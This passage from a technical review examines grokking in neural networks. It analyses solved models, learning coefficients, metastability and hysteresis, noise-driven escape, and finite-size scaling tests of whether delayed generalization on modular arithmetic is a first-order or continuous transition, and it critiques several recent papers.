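In the other solved model of Žunkovič and Ilievski, the two classes fill balls of radius 1, centred at distance ε on either side of the origin along the first axis. The student separates them with a plane through the origin. The student makes no errors if the plane misses both balls, which requires the first weight to be at least 1/ε times the length of the weight vector.

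Just before the transition, the plane cuts a thin cap off each ball. A cap of height h has a radius of about √(2h) in the other d − 1 directions, so its volume is proportional to h·h^((d−1)/2). Since h shrinks linearly in time, the test error falls as

(t_ε − t)^((d+1)/2).

The exponent is 1 for d = 1, as before, and 2 for d = 3. It depends on the shape of the data at the edge of each class, not on the penalties or the initial weights. If the density of examples diverges near the edge as (distance)^(−ξ), the exponent drops to (d + 1 − 2ξ)/2.

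Without an L1 penalty, the grokking probability falls exponentially with the dimension d and rises smoothly with the number of examples. A moderate L2 penalty raises the probability, but when the balls just touch (ε = 1), it is zero at any L2 strength. Žunkovič and Ilievski estimate that a well-chosen L1 penalty gives a probability above 91% in any dimension. The L1 penalty helps because it sets small weights exactly to zero, and the correct solution has only one nonzero weight. This advantage depends on the choice of axes, since the correct weight vector would have many nonzero components in rotated coordinates.

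### Learning a cellular automaton

Žunkovič and Ilievski tested the exponents on rule 30, a cellular automaton that updates a row of cells, each +1 or −1. A cell's new state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Their student model summarizes the cells on either side of a given cell by multiplying small matrices, one for each cell, and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. When the matrices are fixed, training changes only the classifier, and the problem resembles the ball model with an irregular cloud of points in place of each ball.

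They trained on all rows of length 3, tested on rows of every length, and examined three sets of random matrices that allowed perfect generalization. The predictions in the table follow from the formula (d + 1 − 2ξ)/2 and their estimates of the effective dimension and ξ.

| Matrices | Effective dimension | ξ | Exponent predicted | Exponent measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
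| Example 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Example 3 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

Žunkovič and Ilievski regard the agreement as reasonable in two of the three cases. But all three values of ξ are above 1, and the derivation assumes a value between 0 and 1, so even the good matches are weak support. The penalties also acted differently than in the ball model. Stronger L2 penalties reduced the share of random matrices that allowed perfect generalization and often lengthened the delay.

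With matrices that encode the two neighbours and nothing else, the average error instead jumped by 1/4 at the end, which Žunkovič and Ilievski call a first-order transition. The neighbours have only four possible combinations, so the classifier corrects a quarter of the cases at once. The rule is the same as before, and the loss is still quadratic, so there are no competing minima. A jump in test error over time can therefore occur simply because the inputs take few distinct values.

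When they also trained the matrices, on all 256 rows of length 8, delayed generalization became typical. The measured exponent was about 2.5 without a penalty, 0.9 with an L2 penalty and 0.7 with an L1 penalty. In the solved models, the penalties don't change the exponent. For the smallest network, the average delay was 0.60 in their time units both without a penalty and with L2, and 0.10 with L1. The L1 penalty was numerically ten times as strong as the L2 penalty, so this isn't a clean comparison. On average, the effective dimension of the learned summaries dropped sharply just before the test error reached zero, but in individual runs a simple structure sometimes appeared while the error was still high.

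## Competing solutions, metastability and training time

The linear models of the last two sections have no barriers, so their delays come from slow movement towards the best solution. A first-order transition would add another source of delay, because a barrier could hold a network in a memorizing state after a generalizing state had become the favoured one. Equilibrium theories like that of Rubin and colleagues do not describe this delay.

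### What a barrier adds

The toy free energy from the opening section, F(x) = x² − u·x⁴ + x⁶, illustrates the effect. Here x = 0 is the memorizing state, the outer minimum is the generalizing state, and u is the amount of data. A system of size M needs roughly exp(M·B) attempts to escape a minimum, where B is the height of the barrier. For M = 100, the table gives the value of u at which this waiting time equals the length of the experiment.

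| Attempts | Memorizing state gives way as u rises | Generalizing state gives way as u falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.76 | 1.90 |
| 100,000 | 2.41 | 1.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.10 | 1.99 |

At equilibrium, both switches would occur at u = 2. In a short experiment, the system starts generalizing only when u is well above 2, then keeps generalizing until u falls somewhat below 2. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis. The gap between the two switching points closes after about 2.7 million attempts for M = 100, and after about 7 × 10¹² for M = 200. Since slow training alone can also produce a gap, measuring how the gap changes with training time, noise and system size is more informative than finding that one exists.

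### A free energy for separate solutions

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a free energy for comparing solutions in different regions of a network's weight space. For the region around one solution it is

F = n·L + λ·log n,

up to smaller terms, where L is the average training loss at the solution and λ is its learning coefficient. This F is not divided by the system size, so the odds between two regions are simply the exponential of the difference in F.

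The second term measures the volume of weights that fit nearly as well as the best ones. In Bayesian inference, weights with loss L(w) count in proportion to exp(−n·L(w)), so only those with a loss within about 1/n of the minimum matter. The learning coefficient λ is defined as the exponent in this volume, because the weights with a loss within ε of the minimum occupy a volume proportional to ε^λ for small ε, apart from logarithms. Setting ε = 1/n gives a volume of about n^(−λ), whose negative logarithm is λ·log n. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, each weight contributes ½ to λ. A weight contributes ¼ if the loss rises only as the fourth power of its distance from the optimum, and nothing if it doesn't affect the loss.

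Suppose that one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a learning coefficient 10 higher. They are equally favoured when

0.01·n = 10·ln n,

or n ≈ 9,100. With 5,000 examples the simpler solution is favoured by a factor of about e³⁵, and with 15,000 the more accurate one by about e⁵⁴. The favoured region changes abruptly, as in a first-order transition.

This crossing does not carry over to grokking, because both the memorizing (mem) and the generalizing (gen) solution fit the training data. With L close to zero for both, the difference in F is (λ_mem − λ_gen)·log n. Its sign is the same for every n above 1, so if the generalizing solution has the smaller coefficient, it is favoured at every size and there is no threshold. If the memorizing solution had a slightly lower loss, there would be a crossing, but in the wrong direction, with memorization favoured at large n.

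### Why memorizing must become more expensive

The formula compares fixed solutions as n grows, but a network that has memorized n examples usually has to change to fit the next one. An argument like the one for the perceptron gives a lower bound on the free energy of memorizing. A random network drawn from the prior has some probability of giving a particular list of n labels. There are pⁿ possible lists and their probabilities add up to 1, so the average probability is p^(−n). The free energy of fitting random labels is therefore at least n·ln p on average. A network that computes the whole addition table fits every part of it, so its free energy never exceeds some fixed value C. If the true labels are as hard to memorize as random ones, the generalizing state becomes favoured at n = C/ln p at the latest, provided the table contains that many pairs.

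Varma and colleagues propose that memorizing a larger training set takes larger weights. Larger output scores lower the training loss, but weight decay penalizes the weights that produce them. Varma and colleagues call a mechanism inside the network efficient if it produces large scores with small weights. As the training set grows, a memorizing mechanism becomes less efficient because it has to store more, while a generalizing one works unchanged. The critical dataset size is the size at which the two are equally efficient.

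To test this, they trained transformers on random labels, which can only be memorized. They compared these with transformers trained on large, correctly labelled sets, and kept only those that got more than 95% of their output from the waves that compute addition. To produce the same output score, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as n grew, while the weights of the generalizing networks did not depend on n. Efficiency also varied considerably between random seeds, so each run has its own critical size.

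Gu and colleagues' proof includes a version of this difference, measured by the product of two weight-matrix norms. They bound this product for solutions that fit a training set, but do not count those solutions. A network can compute the whole addition table with a norm product of order p·√(log p). At a fixed training fraction, a network that fits the training pairs but is confidently wrong on a fixed share of the table almost always needs a norm product of at least order p^(5/4), up to logarithmic factors. Memorizing therefore requires a larger norm product for sufficiently large p. At p = 97, however, p^(1/4) is only 3.1, which is less than ln p, so the bounds do not show which product is larger at the sizes people usually train.

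### Two mechanisms without a barrier

A crossing in efficiency need not produce a jump. In a simplified model, Varma and colleagues give the memorizing and the generalizing mechanism adjustable strengths w_m and w_g. Both produce the same scores on the training data, so the training loss depends only on w_m + w_g. The weight penalty is proportional to

w_m^(2/κ)·P_m² + w_g^(2/κ)·P_g²,

where P_m and P_g are the weight norms that each mechanism needs at strength 1. The number κ describes how scores grow with the weights: multiplying all weights by c multiplies the scores by c^κ.

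If κ is above 2, dividing the strength between the mechanisms costs more than giving it all to one. For κ = 3 and equal norms, an even division costs 26% more than either extreme, so there is a barrier between them and the favoured state jumps when the norms cross. If κ is below 2, dividing the strength is cheaper, and the best ratio is

w_g/w_m = (P_m/P_g)^(2κ/(2 − κ)).

This changes continuously as the memorizing norm increases relative to the generalizing norm. For κ = 1.2, a memorizing norm 10% above the generalizing norm gives a ratio of only 1.33.

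Varma and colleagues used κ = 1.2 in their simulation that reproduces grokking. The delay in this simulation comes from a slow start. Each strength is a product of two trainable numbers, and one factor of the generalizing strength starts at 0.005 instead of 1. Competition between two solutions can therefore produce both a critical dataset size and a grokking delay without a metastable state.

The scores of a plain ReLU network with three layers of weights scale with κ = 3, which would predict a jump. But when Varma and colleagues measured the balance between the two mechanisms in their transformers, it shifted smoothly with n, by six orders of magnitude in total. They caution that the measurement tends to overestimate the generalizing part.

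### Learning coefficients in quadratic networks

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, calculated λ for two-layer quadratic networks like Gromov's. They describe grokking as a move from a memorizing region with a high λ to a generalizing region with a lower one. Each neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights, but scaling one set up and the other down leaves its output unchanged. For a generic solution in a network that is not too wide, this gives

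λ = ½·N·(3p − 1).

For the memorizing solution, they treat the input weights as frozen at their random initial values and count only the output weights. For the widths they consider, λ is then between ½·p·(2p − 1) and ½·p·N.

In Cullen and colleagues' main experiment, p = 53 and N = 1,024, which gives a generalizing value of about 80,900 and a memorizing value between 2,800 and 27,100. These values would favour memorization, the opposite of the proposed order. However, the comparison is unfair because freezing the input weights removes most of the memorizing network's parameters. Cullen and colleagues also point out that the generalizing value is lower if the trained network has fewer effective neurons than N. But the 1,024 neurons would have to act like 343 or fewer for the generalizing value to fall below even the upper memorizing value.

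Scale is also a problem, because the expansion in log n holds for a fixed network as n goes to infinity, but the complete table for p = 53 has only 2,809 pairs, far below the calculated λ.

The measurements support the proposed order better than the formulas do. Cullen and colleagues estimated λ throughout training in 100 runs, using only training data. The estimate peaked after the networks had fitted the data, then fell while held-out accuracy rose sharply. A more conventional measure, the average curvature of the loss, also peaked before the networks generalized, but then rose again while λ kept falling. The final λ grew linearly with both p and N, as the formula predicts.

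These results show that the network moves to a region of larger volume, but the fall in λ does not show whether it crossed a barrier on the way. Cullen and colleagues distinguish which region is favoured from when training moves there, and their theory addresses only the first.

### Adding and removing data

The efficiency account explains why training favors one solution over another, which counting relations between examples could not. If a network that has learned addition continues training on only a few pairs, memorizing those pairs takes smaller weights than computing the sum. Weight decay then removes the general solution even though it still fits every training example, which explains ungrokking.

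The account also predicts that the strength of weight decay does not affect the critical size, because it scales the penalties on both solutions equally. In the ungrokking experiments, the curves of final accuracy against n almost coincided for different strengths. But Power and colleagues found that weight decay lowered the threshold for fresh networks. Both results make sense if weight decay changes how quickly a fresh network generalizes, and therefore whether it does so in the available time, but not which state is eventually favoured.

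Varma and colleagues compared the two directions, though not in a matched sweep. A fresh network reached about 70% held-out accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples. Networks that had first learned the complete table ended at about 70% with 800 to 1,000. If this gap is hysteresis, the equilibrium crossing should lie between these dataset sizes.

Varma and colleagues found the fresh network while deliberately searching for unusual runs that showed semi-grokking, in which accuracy rises late but stops at an intermediate level. They expected semi-grokking where the two mechanisms are about equally efficient. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly ended this way. They suspected that many of these would have generalized fully with more training, and that some of the failed runs would at least have begun to generalize. Longer training could therefore shrink the factor of two between the directions. They conclude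 that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting point affects which solution training finds.

Their comparison of training losses is stronger evidence of metastability. In every run on a reduced training set, the network that started from the general solution ended with a lower training loss than one that started from random weights. Both had converged by the experiment's criteria, so the randomly initialized networks appear to have stopped at a worse minimum. However, very slow progress could look like convergence, and Varma and colleagues mention that it is difficult to train to convergence on small sets.

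The 2023 paper by Rubin and colleagues does not measure hysteresis, and it reports no runs that take a trained network back across the transition. Hysteresis would have been hard to detect in their cubic-teacher networks anyway, because the barriers were so low. Some later work nevertheless credits them with demonstrating it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) does so in its review of earlier research.

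### Tests of the waiting time

If noise drives a network over a barrier, the logarithm of the waiting time should be proportional to the barrier height divided by the noise strength, as in the Arrhenius law of reaction rates. In training on small random batches, the noise strength is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the law in linear networks with three layers of weights. Their control parameter is the weight penalty β, not the amount of data. For one feature with strength c in the data and s in the network, the loss is

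½·(s − c)² + (3β/2)·s^(2/3).

The penalty rises infinitely steeply at s = 0, so a network without the feature is always at a local minimum. A minimum with the feature also exists if β is small enough.

The data had two features, with c = 0.9 and c = 0.8. At β = 0.32, fresh networks learned both within about ten passes over the data. Other networks were first trained with a stronger penalty that removed the weaker feature. After the penalty returned to 0.32, they took about 5,500 passes to learn it again. The training time thus depended strongly on the starting state, but fresh networks never entered the metastable state during ordinary training. This mechanism could explain grokking only if something put them there.

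Ersoy and Wiesner then measured the escape time at five learning rates, with 50 runs at each. The logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in the inverse learning rate (R² = 0.991). If there were no barrier and the escape time were simply proportional to the inverse learning rate, the same fit would still give R² = 0.91 on these five points. The measurements therefore favour the Arrhenius law, but less decisively than 0.991 suggests.

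The barrier height is harder to reconcile with the theory. The slope of the line implies 0.15, but Ersoy and Wiesner calculate 0.003 from the loss. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in weight space. In the standard theory they use, however, those directions multiply the waiting time by a factor that does not depend on the noise, which shifts the line without changing its slope. Solving their equations again for c = 0.8 gives a barrier of about 0.028, which is still too low. It also puts the point of equal loss at β = (c/2)^(4/3) ≈ 0.295. At β = 0.32, the state without the weaker feature would already have the lower loss, so the formula does not support their description of that state as metastable.

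Another experiment used only 25 training examples and a much weaker penalty, again starting in the trapped state. Test error stayed high for about 1,500 passes and then dropped sharply. Training error fell at the same time, and the linear network could never fit its noisy examples exactly. The curves resemble grokking, but the network had not fitted the training data before it generalized.

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested a similar law on modular addition. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on 40% of the pairs for p = 53, and 168 of them grokked. For each of these 168, the paper estimates the free energy before and after grokking and compares the difference with the waiting time. The logarithm of the waiting time fell as the difference grew, but R² was low. Lakkapragada considers this consistent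 with the hypothesis, although the formula as written predicts a rise if the effective temperature is positive. A similar test on tiny networks that learn to compress features was inconclusive, because the direction of the trend depended on the method used to detect transitions.

An Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier between the end states, not on the difference between them. In the toy free energy, raising u from 2 to 2.5 increases the drop between the two minima from zero to 0.76 but lowers the barrier only from 0.15 to 0.11. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating barriers as future work. Leaving out the 332 runs that did not grok also excludes any waiting times longer than the experiment, which can distort the trend.

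Grokking does not need noise of this kind. Varma and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so their training had no sampling noise, and Gromov's networks grokked with plain gradient descent. Without noise, a method that takes small enough steps downhill cannot climb a barrier. Larger steps can, and adaptive optimizers sometimes produce sudden jumps in the loss, but Varma and colleagues report no such instabilities in most of their experiments. In these runs, the delay more likely came from slow movement along a path that always led downhill.

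Widely scattered waiting times do not show that a barrier exists either. Gu and colleagues did 30 runs on scrambled addition tables that are all equally hard to learn, and the random seed accounted for about 93% of the variance in the transition time. Chance escapes over a barrier would produce such scatter, but so would differences in the initial weights.

### Slow relaxation without a transition

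In a rival explanation, the memorizing network behaves like a glass. A glass forms when a liquid cools too quickly to crystallize and gets stuck in a disordered arrangement, then rearranges itself ever more slowly towards more stable ones. According to Ersoy and Wiesner's summary, Zhang and colleagues found no entropy barrier in grokking and proposed glassy relaxation instead of a first-order transition. An entropy barrier exists when so few network states lie between memorization and generalization that random movement would rarely find a way through. Without one, generalization could still come late because the network slowly explores a very large number of states.

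The two explanations predict different waiting times. With a single barrier and constant noise, a network that has been stuck for a million steps is no more likely to escape in the next thousand than one that has just become stuck. The standard deviation of the waiting times across identical networks should then be about equal to their mean. In a glass, the state keeps changing during this time, so the chance of further progress depends on how long the network has been training.

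One run by Varma and colleagues shows such intermediate changes. With 1,532 examples, held-out accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million passes, stayed there for another 10 million, then rose to 100% as the size of the weights suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suggest that training found a series of increasingly efficient generalizing mechanisms. A landscape with only two minima would not produce this plateau, but either a series of smaller barriers or a glass could.

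## Measuring the order of the transition in trained networks

Waiting times are only indirect evidence of a barrier. A more direct way to study the order of a transition is to train networks on tasks of different sizes and compare where they end up. This method, which physicists call finite-size scaling, consists of several tests that a supposed transition can fail. Bi and colleagues applied it to modular addition in March 2026.

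### What finite-size scaling tests

At a transition, the curve of the order parameter m against the control parameter keeps getting steeper as the system grows. If the steepening stops at some size, the change is a crossover, which stays smooth in an infinite system.

A steepening curve does not show whether different sizes share one transition point. For this, physicists use the Binder cumulant,

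U₄ = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the brackets average over many copies of the system. If m fluctuates around zero with a Gaussian distribution, as in a disordered magnet, U₄ is 0. If m is always either +m₀ or −m₀, U₄ is 2/3. At a continuous transition between these two phases, U₄ has nearly the same value at every size, so the curves for all sizes cross at one point. The absence of such a crossing can indicate a crossover, according to *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026).

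At a first-order transition, U₄ has a deep minimum instead, because a few copies in the ordered state raise ⟨m⁴⟩ far more than ⟨m²⟩². For the toy free energy from the earlier sections, a hand calculation gives a minimum of about −15 at M = 100, and its depth grows roughly in proportion to M.

Another test uses the susceptibility, which is the system size times the variance of m. Away from a transition, the variance shrinks as one over the size, so the susceptibility stays constant. At a continuous transition the variance shrinks more slowly, and at a first-order transition it doesn't shrink at all, because some copies are in one state and some in the other. The peak of the susceptibility grows without limit with system size at either kind of transition, but levels off at a crossover.

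Finally, a histogram of m at a first-order transition has two peaks, one for each coexisting state. However, finding two peaks at a few system sizes doesn't prove that the transition is first-order. *Critical behavior of O(2)xO(N) symmetric models* gives the example of two-dimensional Potts models, magnets whose spins can take several values. With three or four values, their histograms have two peaks even in fairly large systems, although the transition is continuous.

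### Nearly ten thousand transformers

Bi and colleagues used the modulus p as the system size because a larger prime gives a larger version of the same task, whereas widening the network changes the model being trained. In every run, they trained a two-layer transformer of width 128 with a weight decay of 1 for at most 40,000 steps. A coarse grid combined 13 primes with ten training fractions between 0.15 and 0.80, and a denser grid combined six primes with 11 fractions between 0.36 and 0.46. They used 50 seeds for each combination, for a total of 9,800 runs on addition.

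Their order parameter describes the network's internal representation. They fed up to 7,600 held-out pairs into each trained network, recorded the activations just before the output layer and computed the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. The spectral head–tail contrast (HTC) is

m = ln(sum of the five largest eigenvalues / sum of all the others).

The measure rises when the activations concentrate in a few directions, as they do when a network represents numbers by a few waves. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, such a measure is more convincing than accuracy because accuracy is the quantity to be explained.

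| | Coarse grid | Dense grid |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 53 to 251 | 149 to 397 |
| Training fraction at the crossing | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference against a crossover | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Binder minimum, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The HTC curves became steeper with p, and the U₄ curves crossed near a common training fraction, with no significant drift. The peak variance between seeds grew with p. Bi and colleagues fitted this growth with both a power law and a curve that levels off, and the Akaike information criterion (AIC) favoured the power law on both grids. They found the same pattern for subtraction and multiplication on the coarse grid, with crossings at 0.465 and 0.431.

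The evidence on the order is contradictory. On the dense grid, U₄ became negative for the two largest primes, which hints at a first-order transition. But the HTC values of the 50 seeds formed a single peak at every setting of that grid, with no sign of two coexisting states. Bi and colleagues therefore leave the order unresolved. They also failed to obtain reliable critical exponents. Their estimates of 1/ν, which describes how fast the transition sharpens with size, ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which primes they compared.

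### What the Binder minimum can reveal

The usual reading of U₄ depends on a symmetry that HTC lacks. A magnet's magnetization is equally likely to point up or down, so zero has a physical meaning. For HTC, the zero point is arbitrary. Comparing the average of the five largest eigenvalues with the average of the other 123 would raise every HTC value by ln(123/5) ≈ 3.2 without changing the fluctuations. For a Gaussian distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, this shift changes U₄ from 0.54 to 0.63. It can also move the points where the curves cross.

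Bi and colleagues acknowledge the missing symmetry and use U₄ only to look for crossings and non-Gaussian fluctuations. They describe HTC as positive, but the formula gives −3.2 when all 128 eigenvalues are equal. If the average HTC passes through zero anywhere in the sweep, U₄ dips to about 0 there even with a single Gaussian peak and no transition. If HTC stays well above zero, U₄ should be 2/3 at a continuous transition. *Lattice study of Weak First Order Phase Transitions in D=4* applies this benchmark to the energy of a lattice model, where even a distinctly first-order transition lowers the minimum only to 0.654. Bi and colleagues read the coarse grid's minimum of 0.001 as leaning towards a continuous transition, but by this benchmark it is too low by more than four times its stated uncertainty. Subtracting the average HTC before computing U₄ would remove the ambiguity.

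The negative minimum and the single-peaked histograms contradict each other less than they seem to. Suppose that a network can end in one of two states, with HTC values a and b. As the share of networks in state b grows, U₄ reaches its minimum,

1 − (a² + b²)² / (12a²b²),

when that share is a²/(a² + b²). A minimum of −0.67 requires b to be 4.2 times a, and it occurs when one network in 19 is in state b. That is two or three of the 50 seeds. One of the two checks for double peaks that Bi and colleagues used requires a gap with balanced numbers of seeds on both sides, so it would not count such a small group.

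But with more training data, the two groups should become equal in size and produce a balanced double peak. At p = 397, neighbouring fractions on the dense grid differ by 1,576 training pairs, so a sharp switch could fall between them. This is less likely to have happened at both primes with a negative minimum. A few unusual runs would explain the data equally well, and 50 seeds are too few to distinguish them from a small second peak.

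*The SU(N) Heisenberg model on the square lattice* (2008) reports a similar combination in a simulated quantum magnet, which had a slightly negative Binder cumulant near its transition but a single-peaked histogram. As the system grew, the depth of the dip stayed bounded and its width shrank to zero, so the paper concluded that the transition was almost certainly continuous. Bi and colleagues would need several larger primes to distinguish a continuous transition from a first-order one in this way, because only two of their primes have a negative minimum.

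### Whether there is a transition at all

The test against a crossover uses a flawed definition of susceptibility. Bi and colleagues multiply the variance by the number of seeds, always 50, instead of by the system size. They argue that this factor does not affect whether the peak grows or levels off, but that is true only of a constant factor, and the system size grows with p. At a first-order transition with half of the networks at HTC value a and half at b, the variance is (b − a)²/4 at any size, so their susceptibility would level off just as at a crossover. It would shrink at a continuous transition, according to the scaling formula they quote. A growing variance fits neither kind of transition unless the range of HTC values also grows with p. This is possible because HTC is the logarithm of a ratio, which has no upper limit, but a growing range would not by itself show a transition.

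The AIC differences are also less decisive than they look. Both fitted curves have two adjustable numbers, so the difference is the number of primes times the logarithm of the ratio of their squared errors. The levelling curve's squared error is about 2.4 times the power law's on the coarse grid and about 16 times on the dense grid, but the dense grid has only six data points. The only levelling curve they tried, 1 − e^(−bp), can never grow faster than in proportion to p. A crossover whose peak rises more steeply and levels off later would therefore fit this curve poorly.

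The common crossing is stronger evidence, but it depends on which crossings are counted. Two curves can cross several times, and Bi and colleagues kept only the crossings on what they call the dominant branch. A rougher estimate from the coarse sweep gave 0.411 instead of 0.390, a difference about as large as the whole spread on the dense grid. They also used one random split of the pairs for all 50 seeds of a given p and f. Generalization depends partly on which pairs are in the training set, and adding seeds cannot average out the effect of using a single split.

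A fixed crossing near 40% is also hard to reconcile with other results on the data threshold. Tian measured a critical fraction that fell roughly as (log p)/p, which would more than halve it between p = 149 and p = 397. At p of about 110, the transformers of Singh and colleagues and of Varma and colleagues generalized from 30% of the pairs or fewer. The two-layer networks of Truong and colleagues generalized modulo 59 at every fraction tested from 30% to 65%. The size of their weights when they generalized varied by only 3% over this range, with no unusual change near 40%.

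The training budget may explain part of the discrepancy. With 512 examples per step, 40,000 steps at f = 0.4 amount to about 325 passes over the training set for p = 397, but more than 10,000 for p = 53. Larger primes therefore had much less training per example, which could raise their apparent threshold and hide its fall as p grows. When Truong and colleagues held the weights at a fixed size, the delay grew exponentially with that size, so some runs that seemed never to generalize were only delayed.

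The fixed width could have the same effect. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that wider transformers need fewer examples to generalize on modular addition. A width of 128 may be more than enough for 53 numbers but barely enough for 397, and Bi and colleagues warn that capacity could become the bottleneck at much larger primes. Their crossing may therefore mark where this transformer generalizes within 40,000 steps, rather than the threshold after unlimited training.

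### Individual seeds near the threshold

In Ootani's much smaller transformer, the all-or-nothing outcomes near the threshold look like two peaks, but accuracy tends to cluster at both ends of its range anyway, because it cannot exceed 100% and rarely falls below chance. HTC has no such limits.

Ootani also tested how easily the outcome changes. Changing only the number of processor threads alters the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. With the same seed and data, this flipped the outcome in 49 of 300 comparisons, and moving from a CPU to a GPU flipped it in 19 of 100. Neither change had a detectable effect on the overall success rate. This sensitivity would be expected if training passes close to a boundary between two final states, but also if many runs generalize close to the time limit.

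The scatter of the generalization times is more informative, because chance escapes over a single barrier would make their standard deviation about equal to their mean. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, repeated ten settings with five seeds each and found a typical standard deviation of only 8% of the mean. The largest was 18%, for a setting with weak weight decay in which some runs failed to generalize within the limit of 150,000 steps. These results make a single barrier an unlikely cause of the delay above the threshold, but the training fractions were 30% or more, so they provide little evidence about what happens right at the threshold.

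Kataria's main experiment covered 384 settings of two-hidden-layer networks, mostly with one seed each. Among the runs that generalized, the time to generalize scaled as the training fraction to the power −2.04. This power law does not diverge at any positive fraction, but the experiment tested only four fractions, the smallest being 30%. Power and colleagues' measurements on permutations, at training fractions between 25% and 30%, give a local exponent of about −9 to −11, as expected if the time rises much more steeply near a threshold.

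Kataria also reports a sharp phase boundary at a weight decay of about 1, below which networks never generalize. However, at some weaker settings more than half of the runs generalized, and the rest had not generalized when they reached the step limit. The data are therefore compatible with generalization slowing as weight decay weakens, with no boundary.

### Critical points in training time

Several 2026 papers report critical behaviour at the moment a network generalizes. Their control parameter is training time, so they describe a change within a run rather than the change at the data threshold.

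In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, Wang (2026) studied the gradient, the list of changes to the weights computed during training. The method links the weights in a random graph. Each gradient entry in the top tenth passes part of its value to its neighbours, which can push them over the same threshold and start a cascade. The size of the largest cascade grows as the number of weights to the power D. For addition modulo 59, with 80% of the pairs in the training set, D fell from 1.12 before generalization to 0.92 after it. Wang measured training time relative to the epoch at which each run generalized.

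Wang interprets D crossing 1 as a dimensional phase transition. But D is close to 1 almost by construction, because a tenth of the entries in every gradient exceed the limit, whatever the network's size. Over the 17-fold range of sizes, the change in D from 1.12 to 0.92 alters the relative size of the largest cascades by a factor of about 1.8. Such a shift in the gradients may well accompany generalization, but it doesn't establish a singularity.

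In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026), D instead rose from 0.90 to 1.20. The task was XOR, and all four possible inputs were used for both training and testing, so the experiment could not show delayed generalization and had no data threshold. Wang interprets the opposite directions as attraction to a shared critical state at D = 1. In both cases, however, D passed through 1 and moved away from it, whereas a system usually settles near an attractor.

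In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Gromov's quadratic network on half of the pairs for p = 97. They used training time and weight decay as control parameters and the total squared weight as the order parameter. To predict critical exponents, they adapted the renormalization group, a method that repeatedly merges neighbouring parts of a system and tracks how the couplings between them change. Neurons have no natural neighbours, so Chen and colleagues first arranged them in a line by how strongly they interact.

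The five predicted exponents agreed with direct measurements to within 10%, but they all derive from two growth factors, 1.57 and −1.62, which are so close in magnitude that the predictions depend on essentially one number. The location of the critical point is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues placed it at epoch 145, where test accuracy rose fastest. In a large system, the variance of their order parameter should peak at the same point, but it peaked at epoch 118.

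Their runs do, however, provide evidence about barriers. All 30 reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182, although each had different initial weights and a different split of the data. The relative spread of the generalization times also shrank as p grew. With this much data and a very strong weight decay of 15, generalization was almost as predictable as in the linear models, which have no barriers.

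Researchers have made similar claims about small language models. Hong and Hong track the statistics of correct and incorrect words during training, so their transition also occurs over training time.

### Whether the features jump

If generalization reflects an abrupt change in what the network represents, measures of its features should jump when accuracy rises. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) tracked features and accuracy in a ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons, trained on 80% of the pairs for addition modulo p = 31. They measured the Fourier fraction, the share of the variation in the hidden activations that depends only on the sum a + b modulo p. A network can reach perfect accuracy without a large Fourier fraction. The quadratic cosine network with the widest possible margin has a Fourier fraction of only 0.4, because its neurons also produce waves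 in other combinations of a and b.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fixed a window from update 4,500 to 12,000 before drawing the 20 evaluation runs. In this window, every network classified all its training pairs correctly, and the training loss varied by less than 8%. Held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92% and 98%, while the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

They also tested how useful the hidden features were by fitting a new output layer to the training pairs at various times, without putting it into the network. In every run, this new layer was already above 90% accurate on held-out pairs at update 6,500, while the network's own output layer reached 90% only between updates 9,600 and 11,700. Accuracy rose late partly because the network's output layer improved more slowly than its features. As with the accuracy cutoff in linear regression, a gradual change inside the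 network can look abrupt when one counts only right and wrong answers.

The optimizer was unusual, which limits how far this result extends. Each update had a fixed length however small the gradient was, and in the hidden layer it moved the weights equally along all the main directions of the gradient. The weights could therefore keep moving while the loss was flat. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained deeper networks with fixed-length steps along the ordinary gradient, the networks still generalized, but the loss kept falling as they did.

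A gradual rise in the Fourier fraction doesn't rule out a first-order transition either. The measure sums over all neurons, so it would also rise gradually if they switched one after another, as in the mixed phase of the mean-field theory. Detecting such jumps would require a histogram over single neurons, like the one Rubin and colleagues made for the cubic teacher. The experiment also covers only one amount of data at p = 31. In similar one-layer runs at p = 47, 61 and 101, no network met the criterion that accuracy and features rise while the loss stays flat, so these runs can't be used to judge whether the change sharpens as p grows.

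### The threshold in text data

Most of the evidence comes from arithmetic, where a single rule gives every answer. In January 2024, Zhu, Fu and colleagues looked for a data threshold in small transformers that classify IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews (*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*). To make these networks grok, they started with weights ten times the usual size and used weak weight decay. On IMDB reviews, test accuracy stayed at chance for about 350,000 steps and then rose to 87%.

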